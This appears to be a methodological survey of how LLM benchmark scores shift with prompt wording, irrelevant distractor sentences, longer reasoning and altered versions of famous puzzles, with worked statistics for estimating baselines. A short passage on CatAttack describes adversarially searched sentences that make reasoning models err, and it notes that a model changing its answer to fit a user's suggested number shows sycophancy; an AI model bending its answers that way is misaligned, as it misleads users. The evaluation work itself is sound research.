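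They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates, which varied the instructions and the answer format. They first used conventional scoring methods where these existed. For multiple-choice questions, this meant comparing the probabilities that the model gave to the options. For free text, a program extracted the answer and compared it with the reference. They then gave another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, the question, the correct answer and the written reply, and had it judge whether the reply matched the correct answer.

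On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 ranged from 25% to 90% under conventional scoring, depending on the template. The standard deviation was 28 points, compared with half a point under the AI judge. The judge also made the ranking of four open models steadier, raising the average rank correlation between templates from 0.30 to 0.92. A good scoring program can do as well as a judge. On the MATH benchmark, where the program recognised equivalent expressions, the correlation was already 0.96 and the judge barely changed it.

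These results weaken the earlier ones because Sclar and colleagues mostly ranked options by probability, and Mizrahi and colleagues used exact string matching for many of their tasks.

These results don't show that wording is harmless, though. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, the re-scoring changed two things at once, since the older method never used written replies. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, the rank correlation for the four open models rose only from 0.15 to 0.50. A steady average can also hide changes in individual answers. Hua and colleagues had people check the replies to 50 questions per benchmark, each answered under all 12 templates. For 27% of the questions, and 48% of those on GPQA, the answer was right with some templates and wrong with others.

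Those percentages are too high to use as a baseline for comparing two prompts, because 12 templates offer many more chances of a disagreement. A better figure follows from the agreement score that Hua and colleagues report, a Fleiss' kappa ($\kappa$) of 0.81, which corrects for agreement by chance. If $p$ is the overall share of correct answers, two randomly chosen templates disagree on a share of questions equal to

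$$(1-\kappa)\cdot 2p(1-p)$$

This is largest when $p$ is one half, so the flip rate between two templates was at most about 9%.

An AI judge can also add variation of its own. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) compared two equivalent judging prompts on ten questions that asked the judge to pick the better of two replies. GPT-4o-mini preferred the same reply under both prompts on eight questions, and GPT-4.1-mini on seven. Checking a reply against a known answer is easier, and Hua and colleagues' results hardly changed when they used GPT-4o-mini as the judge for ARC-Challenge.

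### Newer models

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compared individual answers on a larger scale in *Same Question, Different Answers*, giving 13 models paraphrased questions from two factual and two mathematical benchmarks. They first filtered out paraphrases that changed the meaning. Average accuracy usually moved by less than five points. On the factual benchmark SimpleQA, GPT-4.1 got 38.3% of the questions right with the original wording and 38.4% by majority vote across the different wordings. Yet the majority result differed from the original one for 14% of the questions, for instance because a wrong answer had become right, and the gains and losses almost cancelled out. Only 3% of GPT-4.1's results changed in this way on the school maths problems in GSM8K, so a baseline from one kind of task can't be used for another.

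*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that the models with the most consistent answers were often inaccurate, so a low baseline does not show that a model is skilled.

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, measured several kinds of change separately. The table gives the loss of accuracy, in percentage points, from the original prompt to the worst variant of each kind, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks:

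| Change to the prompt | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) |
|---|---|---|
| Typos and other word-level errors | 6.5 | 9.3 |
| Extra spaces, quotation marks or line breaks around the prompt | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| Added personas, emotional phrases or explanations | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| Paraphrases | 0.4 | 5.7 |

The last two rows show why the baseline matters. GPT-5 lost 4.8 points when personas and emotional phrases were added, but it lost even more from plain paraphrases, so the 4.8-point loss may not be a framing effect. For Claude Opus 4.5, the two losses differ by about one point. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt only once, so they could not separate the effect of wording from variation between runs. Letting Claude Opus 4.5 reason step by step reduced its average loss from word-level errors only from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

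The best evidence on repeated runs for the models of late 2026 comes from Google. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 136 groups of four closely related easy problems, running every prompt six times. They used these runs to estimate how often a model would get all four problems in a group right four times each, which takes 16 correct answers. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.8% of single attempts correctly and would pass this stricter test on 92.4% of the groups. For Claude Opus 5.5, the figures were 91.2% and 63.0%. On average, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model failed in all six runs and half from prompts with mixed results, a difference that can't be seen in a single run.

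These figures are not baselines for ordinary prompts, because Kelly and colleagues selected problems that models had failed, more than half of the groups involve images, and the related problems can have different answers. In one group, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, although nobody had intended it to be harder. It accounted for 78 failed runs, compared with 11 for the other three problems combined. A tester who relies on a single paraphrase could also happen to choose an unusually hard one.

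For some tasks, rewording alone has almost no effect on the overall results. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) asks models which of two things they would deal with first, such as a watercolour left out in the rain or a dog already wearing its waterproof coat. Four models answered 262 of these questions in the original wording and in a paraphrase, and their overall choices did not shift reliably. Individual answers may still have changed in both directions.

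### Instructions that point to one answer

*How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) examines directing instructions. One experiment used natural language inference, a task in which a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and chooses a label for the pair. The correct label is "entailment" if the premise makes the hypothesis true, "contradiction" if it makes it false, and "neutral" if it leaves the question open. For example, the premise "A man is playing a guitar on stage" is neutral towards the hypothesis "The man is famous".

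Each pair of sentences appeared in four prompts that were identical except for one instruction. The plain version asked for the relation between the sentences. The other three told the model to focus on whether the premise supports the hypothesis, on whether it makes the hypothesis false, or on whether it leaves the hypothesis undecided. All four prompts defined the three labels the same way.

The label changed at least once across the four prompts for 57% of the pairs with SmolLM2-1.7B, 35% with Mistral-7B and 24% with Qwen3-4B. When the instruction stressed uncertainty, Qwen3-4B chose "neutral" 16 percentage points more often. It correctly labelled 97% of the truly neutral pairs, up from 89%, but only 54% of the contradictions, down from 81%, and its overall accuracy fell from 86% to 75%. The shift didn't always follow the instruction, as Mistral-7B chose "entailment" slightly less often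 when told to look for support.

Kim and colleagues did not paraphrase the plain prompt, so nobody knows how many of these labels would have changed from rewording alone. They recommend this test for future work. Their percentages also count a label as changed if it differs across any of four prompts, which makes them higher than a flip rate between two. The move towards "neutral" is better evidence than the flip rate, because there is no reason to expect an ordinary paraphrase to favour one label.

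This result is still not clear evidence of attention bleed, because a model that finds more uncertainty after being told to look for it is partly following the instruction, even if it overdoes it. All three models are also small. For someone who writes bomb stories, the practical lesson is to leave out lines such as "watch for any sign of danger", which would direct the model towards "mine".

### Estimating the baseline

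The following procedure works for any task with a checkable answer:

1. Choose a set of problems and a scoring rule that accepts every correct way of phrasing the answer. Read a sample of the replies marked wrong.
2. Run the original prompts again without any change. *FormInv* (2026) did this with nine models, set to temperature 0 where possible, and found practically no variation, so it could attribute later changes to the paraphrases. At higher temperatures the repeats will differ. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) used temperature 1 and ran each of five prompt variants 30 times, so that it could compare the variants by their average answers.
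3. Write several neutral paraphrases of each problem. Have people confirm that the correct answer is the same, and discard bad paraphrases before looking at the model's answers.
4. Compare each paraphrase with the original prompt, and each dramatic version with the original prompt, using the same number of runs. Comparing the worst of ten paraphrases with a single bomb story would be unfair to the bomb story's effect.
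5. Subtract the paraphrase flip rate from the framing flip rate, and calculate the uncertainty across problems.

Suppose a test has 200 puzzles, each with two possible answers. To keep the arithmetic short, each puzzle has one paraphrase and one bomb story, and the model answers each prompt once, except the original, which it answers twice. The model gets 150 puzzles right in the original wording.

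| Compared with the original run | Changed answers | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same prompt again | 12 (6%) | 6 | 6 |
| Neutral paraphrase | 40 (20%) | 21 | 19 |
| Bomb story | 62 (31%) | 50 | 12 |

The bomb story's flip rate exceeds the baseline by 31 − 20 = 11 percentage points. The tester should not subtract the 6% as well, because the paraphrase comparison already includes the variation between runs.

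The uncertainty depends on which puzzles changed. Suppose 28 changed under both rewordings, 34 only under the bomb story and 12 only under the paraphrase. With $b = 34$, $c = 12$ and $n = 200$, the difference and its standard error are

$$d = \frac{b-c}{n} = 0.11, \qquad SE = \frac{\sqrt{(b+c) - (b-c)^2/n}}{n} \approx 0.033$$

The 95% interval runs from about 5 to 17 points, so the bomb story changed more answers than the paraphrase did. If each puzzle had several paraphrases and stories, the tester would resample whole puzzles to get the interval. The tester still needs a neutral story as a control.

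The 11 points understate the harm. The bomb story lowered the number of correct answers by 38, while the paraphrase lowered it by only 2 because its changes nearly cancelled out. Measured by accuracy, the framing effect is (38 − 2)/200, or 18 points, with an interval of about 12 to 24. The direction of the changes can reveal an effect when the flip rates are equal. If a bomb story and a paraphrase each changed 40 of 200 answers, the difference in flip rates would be zero. But if all the story's changes were from right to wrong and the paraphrase's were split evenly between the two directions, the story would have lowered accuracy by 20 points and the paraphrase would not have lowered it at all.

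## Testing whether irrelevant details change the answer

A distractor, unlike a paraphrase, adds new information to the prompt, but that information doesn't affect the correct answer. A distractor test measures how often the model's answer changes when a distractor is added.

Most of these tests use school maths problems because a program can easily check the answers. In one problem, Jeanne has 5 tickets and wants to go on three fairground rides, which cost 5, 4 and 4 tickets. The answer is that she needs 8 more tickets, whether or not the problem mentions that her neighbour rides 8 kilometres to the bus station every day.

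### Choosing the distractor

The fairground problem comes from GSM-IC, an early benchmark of this kind. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*. They took 100 problems from GSM8K and inserted one irrelevant sentence just before the question, varying its topic, the person it mentioned and the size of its number. This produced 58,052 problems. They tested two OpenAI models of the time, Codex and GPT-3.5, on 4,000 of them.

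With one worked example in the prompt, Codex solved 95.0% of the original problems but only 72.4% of those with an added sentence. Its accuracy depended on the kind of sentence:

| Choice | Harder version | Easier version |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Close to the problem: 63.1% | Unrelated, such as a shoe size: 80.7% |
| Person | Linked to a character, such as "Jeanne's sister": 68.3% | A new name: 76.6% |
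| Number | Similar in size to those in the problem: 70.2% | Much larger or smaller: 74.6% |

The topic made the most difference, with a gap of 17.6 points between related and unrelated sentences. This gap is better evidence than the fall from 95.0%, because Shi and colleagues kept only problems that at least one of their prompting methods could solve. Almost any change to the prompt might lower the score a little on problems selected this way, and they did not measure the effect of a neutral paraphrase.

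A distractor can cause an error even if the model never calculates with it. In one problem, Maria buys an $8 bar of soap every two months, so she spends $48 a year. A sentence added to the problem described a neighbour who buys shampoo every 10 months. With one prompt, the model used the 10 months to calculate Maria's purchases and answered $960. With another, it repeated the sentence about the neighbour, didn't use the 10, and answered $96. A tester who looks only for the distractor's number in the calculations would miss the second kind of error.

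Shi and colleagues also found that Codex solved every version of only 6% of the problems. This is a strict measure, since each problem had about 40 versions. A model with an independent 98% chance of solving each version would solve all 40 versions of only about 45% of the problems.

The distractor needs checking too. In the fairground problem, the neighbour's 8 kilometres happen to match the correct answer, so a model that copied the number would get the problem right. Another GSM-IC problem asks for Jessica's age and adds a sentence about the age of Claire's father. The answer doesn't change, but the father would have been 14 when Claire was born, which might make a careful reader suspect a mistake.

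A distractor can also help the model answer correctly. *Llama See, Llama Do* reports that Llama 3.1 8B tended to complete "In Argentina, people speak the language of" with words like "love" or "football". After a sentence about Russian being the main language of Russia, it favoured words like "Spanish", because the extra sentence made clear what kind of answer was wanted. A distractor can help more directly if it includes the answer. *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) describes a filter that rejects long distractor passages containing the correct answer or words close to it in meaning.

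Testers also have to choose where to put the distractor. Shi and colleagues put it just before the question, while other researchers have put it at the start, in the middle or after the question. Because their distractors and tasks differ too, comparing their results doesn't isolate the effect of position. To measure that effect, a tester has to move the same sentence to different places in the same problem.

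### Details that seem to matter

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) used distractors that are harder to dismiss. In its GSM-NoOp problems, the added remark is about the same things as the question. For example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

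The same study included problems with an extra clause that does affect the answer, such as a further price cut in a phone tariff. These help to separate the effect of irrelevance from that of a longer problem:

| Model | No extra clause | Extra clause that matters | Extra clause that doesn't matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 92.7% | 95.4% | 77.4% |
| o1-mini | 94.5% | 94.3% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 93.9% | 63.1% |
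| Gemma 2 27B | 88.3% | 80.7% | 30.0% |
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7% | 63.4% | 18.0% |

GPT-4o's accuracy fell by one point when the extra clause affected the answer and by 32 points when it did not. The added length alone can't explain this difference, especially since the relevant clause also made the calculation harder. Extended reasoning did not prevent the errors in the two o1 models, which were early reasoning models, although o1-preview's accuracy fell the least.

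### Sentences about cats

Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, instead used three sentences that could follow any maths problem. They called the method CatAttack, after the sentence "Interesting fact: cats sleep for most of their lives." The other two were advice to save at least 20% of earnings and the question "Could the answer possibly be around 175?" In one example, the task was to find the probability of at least 10 heads in 12 coin flips if the first two are heads. The correct answer is 7/128, but with the cat fact at the end the model answered 7/32.

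The main test used 225 problems and two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 and a smaller model trained on R1's output. R1 normally got 1.5% of the problems wrong. Rajeev and colleagues report that this rose to 4.5% with the three sentences, which is the source of the widely repeated claim of a threefold increase.

That comparison is unfair, because the 4.5% counts a problem as failed if any of the three sentences led to an error. R1 had three chances to fail instead of one. If 1.5% is the error rate of a single run and errors are independent, three runs of the unchanged problem would produce at least one error in

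$$1 - (1 - 0.015)^3 \approx 4.4\%$$

of cases. For the smaller model, the same calculation gives 8.2%, and the reported figure is 8.0%. In practice errors tend to cluster on the same hard problems, which would make the expected figures lower, so the sentences may still have had some effect. But a fair test would compare them with three runs of the original problem.

The results for single sentences do not have this flaw. The hint about 175 doubled R1's error rate, and the savings advice raised it by a factor of 1.7. The cat fact left it unchanged, although Rajeev and colleagues write in their abstract that it more than doubles the chance of an error. Doubling a rate of 1.5% on 225 problems means about seven errors instead of three or four, so even the hint's effect is uncertain. The published example of the hint is also faulty because it shows the answer changing from 171.43 to 160, which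 is the correct answer.

Safety News' *Outfox AI with a cat* reports that error rates rose by up to 700% for some models in the version of the study published at a conference. When errors are rare, a large percentage increase can be a small absolute one. If a model normally gets 1% of problems wrong, a 700% increase raises that to 8%, which still leaves 92% correct.

*Adding an Spurious Phrase Makes Models Fail 3x More Often*, a blog post on the study, points out that the sentences came from a search for phrases that confuse models, so they were not typical irrelevant remarks either. *The Intrusion Pathway* measured the effect of such selection by comparing the most damaging sentence for each question with a random one, one of median effect, and a single fixed one. The harm grew with the strength of the selection. A tester who wants to know how often ordinary irrelevant details cause errors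 should therefore pick distractors at random.

The added sentences also made answers longer. R1's answer was more than twice its original length in about 16% of cases. Some of these increases would happen without the added sentences, since a reasoning model's answers vary in length between runs.

### Increasing the number of distractors

*How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces GSM-DC, a benchmark with a controlled number of distractors. A program builds a network of quantities that depend on one another and marks the path that leads to the answer. It then adds distractors, which are quantities outside this path, and turns the whole network into sentences.

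In a simple item, the Arts Campus has 3 T&T Supermarkets, and the Science Park has one more Zion Market than that. The Engineering Campus has as many Zion Markets as T&T Supermarkets. The question is how many Zion Markets the Science Park has. The answer is 4. The sentence about the Engineering Campus is the distractor.

Yang and colleagues tested six models with 1 to 15 distractors, using 100 problems for each combination of settings. On problems that take five steps to solve, xAI's Grok-3-Beta fell from a score of 43% with one distractor to 19% with fifteen, and GPT-4.1 fell from 26% to 2%.

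In these figures, a solution counts as correct only if every equation is right and uses only quantities that the model has already defined. The share of correct final answers also declined but stayed relatively high. The problems use arithmetic modulo 5, which keeps only the remainder after division by 5, so that 4 × 4 equals 1. This may cause errors of its own. Adding distractors also makes the prompt longer, so part of the decline could come from length.

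Yang and colleagues summarise the trend as a power law, in which the error rate $E$ grows with the number of distractors $m$:

$$E \propto m^{\delta}$$

For Grok-3-Beta, the estimated $\delta$ is about 0.11 for two-step problems and 0.49 for five-step problems, so distractors do more harm when the solution is longer. But the formula can't be used for prediction. The model's error rate on five-step problems was 57% with one distractor, and an exponent of 0.49 would raise it to an impossible 215% or so with fifteen.

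The kind of distractor matters as well as the number. *DAGGER* (2026) compares three kinds in Bengali maths problems: quantities that belong to someone or something else, other properties of the same thing, and events that leave the result unchanged. Error rates were highest for the first kind, at 46% to 94% depending on the model, but the ranges for the other two (24% to 81% and 27% to 86%) overlap with it considerably. As in GSM-IC, details tend to distract most when they resemble the facts the model needs.

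### When longer reasoning makes the answer worse

Longer reasoning could help a model notice that a detail is irrelevant, but it also gives the model more time to find a use for that detail. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, looked for tasks on which accuracy falls as reasoning gets longer. Test-time compute is the computation a model uses to produce an answer, and inverse scaling means that more of it makes the result worse.

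Their simplest task begins with a sentence such as "You have an apple and an orange" and ends with "Calculate how many fruits you have". The answer is always 2. One to five distractors appear between the two sentences, either numerical statements, for instance about probabilities, or snippets of Python code. There were 2,500 questions of each type.

Gema and colleagues varied the length of the reasoning in two ways. In the controlled set-up, they told the model how much to reason, using words like "think harder" and, for most models, a limit on the number of tokens. In the natural set-up, they let the model decide, took five answers to each question and ranked them by length. The results with longer reasoning differed between models:

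| Distractor and set-up | Claude Opus 4 | DeepSeek R1 | OpenAI o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers, controlled | Fell from nearly 100% to about 85–90% | No comparable fall | Stable |
| Numbers, natural | Similar fall | Fell from 70% to 30% with five distractors | Weak decline |
| Code, controlled | Fell from nearly 100% to about 80% | No significant change | Improved |
| Code, natural | Fell, but less | No significant change | Improved with one distractor, unclear with more |

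Gema and colleagues read the models' reasoning and found that a model would often consider the simple answer and then go back to the distractors. Yet Opus 4 had answered almost every question correctly with little or no reasoning.

Showing that the extra length caused the errors is harder. The natural set-up compares answers to the same question, so differences in question difficulty can't explain the pattern. But a model may write more because it has already gone off track. The controlled set-up avoids this problem, but a model told to think harder may assume that a trivial question has a catch. Opus 4 got worse in both set-ups, which makes either explanation less convincing on its own.

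Results on other tasks were mixed. In one, the models predicted students' grades from facts such as study hours, sleep and stress levels. With longer reasoning, Opus 4 relied less on study hours, the best predictor, and more on sleep and stress. Showing the models a few examples of other students and their grades largely corrected this. On logic puzzles with many clues, all three models got worse with longer reasoning in the natural set-up but showed no consistent pattern in the controlled one.

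Longer reasoning did not worsen performance on GSM8K, GSM-IC or two other sets of arithmetic problems. It is therefore a risk on only some tasks with distractors, and a tester should try more than one reasoning setting before deciding how easily a model is distracted.

### Results from newer models

The original GSM-IC figures are out of date. In 2025, Gema and colleagues reported that the reasoning models they tested kept a high accuracy on that benchmark even with long reasoning, whereas Codex had failed more than a quarter of the problems. The GSM-NoOp scores describe models from 2024, and Claude Opus 4, o3 and R1 have all had successors, so none of these percentages should be applied to Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

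Irrelevant text doesn't always hurt performance. The irrelevant clauses in CORE-100 left Llama 4 Scout's accuracy practically unchanged, and the personas and emotional phrases in Brittlebench barely lowered Claude Opus 4.5's performance.

Smaller reasoning models still had this weakness in 2026. Those in the *DAGGER* study lost 14.2 to 19.9 points when the problems contained distractors. They did better than ordinary models but generated about five times as many tokens per problem. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) reused the numerical version of the fruit-counting task to test the small model Qwen3-4B-Thinking, which still made errors.

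### Can a reader assume that every detail matters?

People usually mention a detail for a reason. The philosopher Paul Grice described relevance as something speakers in a cooperative conversation expect of each other, and school maths problems rarely include a fact that the solution doesn't need. A model that uses every detail may be reading the prompt as a person would. Gema and colleagues accept that considering all the information provided "may be a desirable behavior".

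This objection is reasonable for some items. One GSM-NoOp problem is to find how much more 10 loaves of sourdough at $9 each cost than 10 muffins at $3 each, "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". The official answer is $60, because giving bread away doesn't change what it cost. Both o1 models left out the donated items and answered $39. But the word "if" makes the donation a condition of the question, and it is hard to see why anyone would include it unless it was meant to affect the answer.

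The savings advice in CatAttack is a borderline case of an irrelevant detail. In the original problem, Kim spends $25,000 to open a store, has expenses of $1,500 a month and recovers her costs in 10 months, so her monthly revenue is $4,000. With the advice to save 20% of earnings added, the model answered $4,625. It had apparently treated the advice as part of the problem, because $4,625 is the revenue Kim would need if she saved a fifth of her monthly profit and recovered her costs from the rest (2,500 / 0.8 + 1,500). This is understandable, although the advice addresses the reader and not Kim.

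Other errors are harder to excuse, because assuming that a detail is relevant doesn't justify an answer that contradicts the question. Liam buys school supplies that now cost $291 in total, and the problem asks what he should pay now, "assuming that due to inflation, prices were 10% cheaper last year". The word "assuming" may lead a reader to look for a use for last year's prices, but "now" rules it out. o1-preview still applied the discount and answered $261.90. In the problem about Oliver's kiwis, a reader may wonder why the small ones are mentioned, but they still count toward the total.

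Sentences about shoe sizes or sleeping cats have no sensible connection to the question. The hint about 175 is different because the user seems to be suggesting an answer. A model that changes its answer to fit the hint is showing sycophancy rather than attention bleed.

The experiments also provide some evidence against the objection. When Shi and colleagues told Codex it could ignore irrelevant information, its accuracy rose from 72.4% to 77.8%, which recovered only about a quarter of the loss. Taking the most common of 20 answers raised accuracy to 88.1%. If Codex had consistently treated the extra sentence as relevant, a majority vote would mostly have repeated the mistake, so many of the errors probably came from unstable reasoning.

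Mirzadeh and colleagues gave models eight solved GSM-NoOp problems in which the correct solution ignores the extra remark. A person would soon learn to ignore these remarks, but Llama 3 8B did no better with the examples than without them, and Phi-3 did slightly worse. Both are small models from 2024, and a current model might well learn from the examples.

Shi and colleagues cite psychological studies in which irrelevant information made some children, and even adults, worse at solving problems. Rajeev and colleagues write that humans ignore sentences like the cat fact, but they give no data. Before using a set of distractors, a tester should have several people solve the problems and remove any item where a substantial share of them use the extra detail. This check might remove the bread problem but would probably keep the kiwi problem.

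## Testing problems that resemble a familiar one

Another way to test whether an association overrides the task is to change a famous problem so that its usual answer becomes wrong. A model that still gives the usual answer has solved the original problem instead of the one in the prompt. The association here is between a whole problem and its published solution, which may appear many times in the training text.

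### One altered puzzle, step by step

Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, edited 97 well-known puzzles as lightly as possible to make each answer obvious. In one of the original puzzles, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and whenever two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. The task is to determine whether they can all end up the same colour.

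They can't. Each meeting lowers two of the counts by 1 and raises the third by 2, so the difference between any two counts either stays the same or changes by 3. For all the chameleons to end up one colour, the other two counts would both have to reach zero, so their starting difference would have to be a multiple of 3. The starting differences are 2, 2 and 4, none of which is a multiple of 3.

The altered version has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13. Each purple one can now meet a yellow one, and after 15 meetings all 47 chameleons are maroon. The answer is yes, and finding it requires no proof. A model that follows the association will repeat the famous argument and answer no.

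A wrong answer could also mean that the model can't solve even the easy problem. To check this, Malek and colleagues rewrote 64 of the easy puzzles with new settings but the same logic. In one puzzle, the chameleons became 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans, and whenever fans of two different teams meet, both switch to the third team. If each Spurs fan meets an Arsenal fan, all 111 people end up as Chelsea fans. Every model did better on the rewritten puzzles than on the same puzzles in the familiar wording, so the familiar wording caused at least some of the errors.

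A tester can measure this effect as

$$F = a_{\text{new}} - a_{\text{familiar}}$$

where both terms are the accuracy on the altered problem, told in a new setting and in the familiar one. If a model gets 80% right in the new setting and 50% in the familiar one, the familiar wording costs it 30 points. It also helps to count how many of the wrong answers match the solution to the original, because an arithmetic slip is not evidence of an association.

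### How often models miss the change

*Recitation over Reasoning* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces RoR-Bench, a benchmark that contains 158 pairs of short text problems in Chinese, most of them at primary-school level. In the original version of one problem, two cars start from cities 300 km apart and drive towards each other at 60 and 70 km/h. They meet after 300/130, or about 2.3 hours. In the altered version, they drive away from each other and never meet. The two Chinese texts differ by a single character.

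Each altered problem had to differ only slightly from the original, have only one reasonable answer and require a different method, not just different numbers. Each model answered every problem five times, and GPT-4o judged the answers. The last column shows the scores when the prompt also included a statement that the problem contained no mistakes and an instruction to take it literally.

| Model | Original | Altered | Altered, told to read literally |
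|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 86% | 30% | 41% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 86% | 23% | 26% |
| OpenAI o3-mini (high) | 86% | 25% | 31% |
| GPT-4.5 | 81% | 27% | 37% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended reasoning | 80% | 25% | 29% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77% | 27% | 35% |
| GPT-4o | 73% | 21% | 28% |

Across all the models tested, scores fell by an average of 52 points from the original problems to the altered ones. Extended reasoning made almost no difference to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on the altered problems.

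The literal-reading instruction tests whether models are correcting what they take to be a misprint. Someone asked when two cars driving apart will meet may well suspect a misprint and answer the question that makes sense. With the instruction, the average fall shrank only to 47 points, so misprint correction explains a small part of it. It explained more of the fall for o1, 11 of the 56 points.

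The 32 altered problems without a solution were especially hard, with o1 getting 14% of them right and DeepSeek R1 3%. But they don't explain the overall result, because leaving them out would raise o1's score on the altered problems only from 30% to about 34%.

Yan and colleagues chose original puzzles that leading models could already solve, which makes the drop in scores look somewhat larger than it would for puzzles chosen at random. Answers were also scored only as right or wrong, so the scores can't show how many of the wrong answers were solutions to the original puzzle.

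A smaller set of 57 image problems gives better evidence that models recognize familiar problems, because many of the images are famous optical illusions. GPT-4.5 fell from 91% on the originals to 18% on the altered versions, while Amazon's Nova Pro fell only from 60% to 52%. Yan and colleagues found that the OpenAI models with the largest falls were much more likely to name the illusion in their replies. Knowing the illusion apparently helped models answer the original question but made them less accurate when the question changed.

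cpldcpu (2024), in *Misguided Attention*, a collection of altered riddles on the code-sharing site GitHub, reverses the Monty Hall problem. In the original, a game show has one car and two goats behind three doors. After the player picks a door, the host, who knows where the car is, opens another door with a goat behind it, and switching doors then wins the car two times out of three. The altered show has two cars and one donkey, and the host reveals a car. The player's first pick now hides a car two times out of three, so the player should stay. According to cpldcpu, most models suggested a strategy that wins the donkey.

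Another item describes a dead cat placed in Schrödinger's box, and the model has to give the probability that the cat is alive. No model got this right consistently. These are informal observations of models from 2024, not measured rates, and later models may have been trained on the altered riddles too. The collection is still a good source of ideas for new tests.

The same kind of error occurs with medical dilemmas. Shelly Soffer and colleagues altered well-known cases in *Pitfalls of Large Language Models in Medical Ethics Reasoning* (2025). Mount Sinai, the New York hospital group where some of them work, describes one based on a classic riddle. In the original, a boy and his father have a car accident, and the surgeon says "he's my son". The surgeon is the boy's mother, which many people miss because they picture a man. The altered version states that the father is the surgeon, yet some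 models still answered that it was the mother. The riddle's usual answer, which people use to expose a stereotype, had become a fixed association.

The other case matters more in practice. In the usual dilemma, religious parents refuse a blood transfusion that would save their child. In the altered version, the parents had agreed to the transfusion, but many models still recommended overriding their refusal. Mount Sinai does not report how often models made either error.

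### The prisoner's dilemma with its labels swapped

*Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models* (Ong, 2026) uses a test based on the prisoner's dilemma, which, unlike an altered riddle, doesn't need a correct answer. Two prisoners each choose to cooperate with the other or to defect. If both cooperate, each serves one year. If both defect, each serves three. If only one defects, he goes free and the other serves five years. When the game repeats, a player using a well-known strategy called tit for tat starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move.

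Ong swapped the words "cooperate" and "defect" throughout the rules, which gave each word the other's consequences but left the game otherwise unchanged. A model that decides by consequences should therefore swap its answer too. If it chooses "defect" in a share $d$ of runs under the standard rules, it should choose "defect" in a share $1-d$ under the swapped rules, whatever the best opening move is.

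GPT-4o and the smaller Mistral-Nemo made the first move 20 times under each set of rules, with and without written reasoning. One prompt named the game. Another left out the name but kept the prisoners and the words "cooperate" and "defect". A third, neutral prompt called the choices X and Y and replaced the prison years with lost dollars. The table gives the share of runs in which the model chose "defect", or Y in the neutral prompt, first under the standard rules and then under the swapped ones.

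| Model | Game named | Game not named | Neutral wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, with reasoning | 0% → 0% | 0% → 35% | 5% → 100% |
| GPT-4o, without | 0% → 0% | 0% → 70% | 25% → 70% |
| Mistral-Nemo, with reasoning | 0% → 0% | 10% → 15% | 11% → 75% |
| Mistral-Nemo, without | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 90% |

When the prompt named the game, both models chose "cooperate" in all 160 runs. That answer is defensible even under the swapped rules, where "cooperate" brings a shorter sentence in a single round whatever the other prisoner does. The error is visible only when comparing answers across the two sets of rules. The models chose the trusting move under the original rules and the selfish move under the swapped rules because both were called "cooperate".

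With neutral wording, the answers mostly followed the consequences. Ong's prompts don't show which change caused this, because the neutral version removed the prisoners and the prison sentences as well as the two loaded words.

GPT-4o's written reasoning suggests that the error arose when the familiar rules replaced part of the stated ones. In one run where the prompt didn't name the game, the model correctly restated the swapped results for the cases where both players make the same choice. But it then wrote that a lone defector goes free, which is true only in the standard game.

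Ong suggests that reasoning may strengthen such presumptions, because GPT-4o switched to "defect" in 7 of 20 runs (35%) with reasoning and 14 of 20 (70%) without. If reasoning made no difference, a gap this large would appear by chance about 6% of the time, by Fisher's test. With neutral wording, GPT-4o adapted better when it reasoned, so the suggestion has little support.

### Impossible tasks that look like calculations

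Altered puzzles are all based on a famous original. Wu and colleagues' SaliTrap benchmark tests whether a familiar type of task can have a similar effect when no published solution exists. Each of its 1,145 items is a request for a plan or calculation that rests on something impossible.

One item involves moving 300 kg of sand 120 metres by hand, but the only container is a funnel with a 6 cm hole that must stay open, so the sand would run out. The item also sets a limit of 8 kg per load and a charge of 8 yuan per trip. If the hole is ignored, the arithmetic is easy. The job would take 38 trips and cost 304 yuan. At the walking speed given, one worker would need more than three and a half hours, so finishing within the required hour would take four workers.

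Other items describe a task that the surroundings make impossible, such as lighting a cigarette lighter under water. Some put events in an impossible order, such as studying the day after tomorrow to improve the result of an exam that has already been marked. The largest group, with 485 items, involves breaking an institution's rules, for instance by paying at a supermarket with amusement park tokens.

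A judge model read each reply and looked for the earliest sign that the writer had noticed the problem. It used separate labels for replies in which the writer noticed the problem and declined the task, noticed it early but did the task anyway, noticed it only after a long calculation, or never objected. Refusals that showed no understanding had their own label. A plain accuracy score would group nearly all of these failures together.

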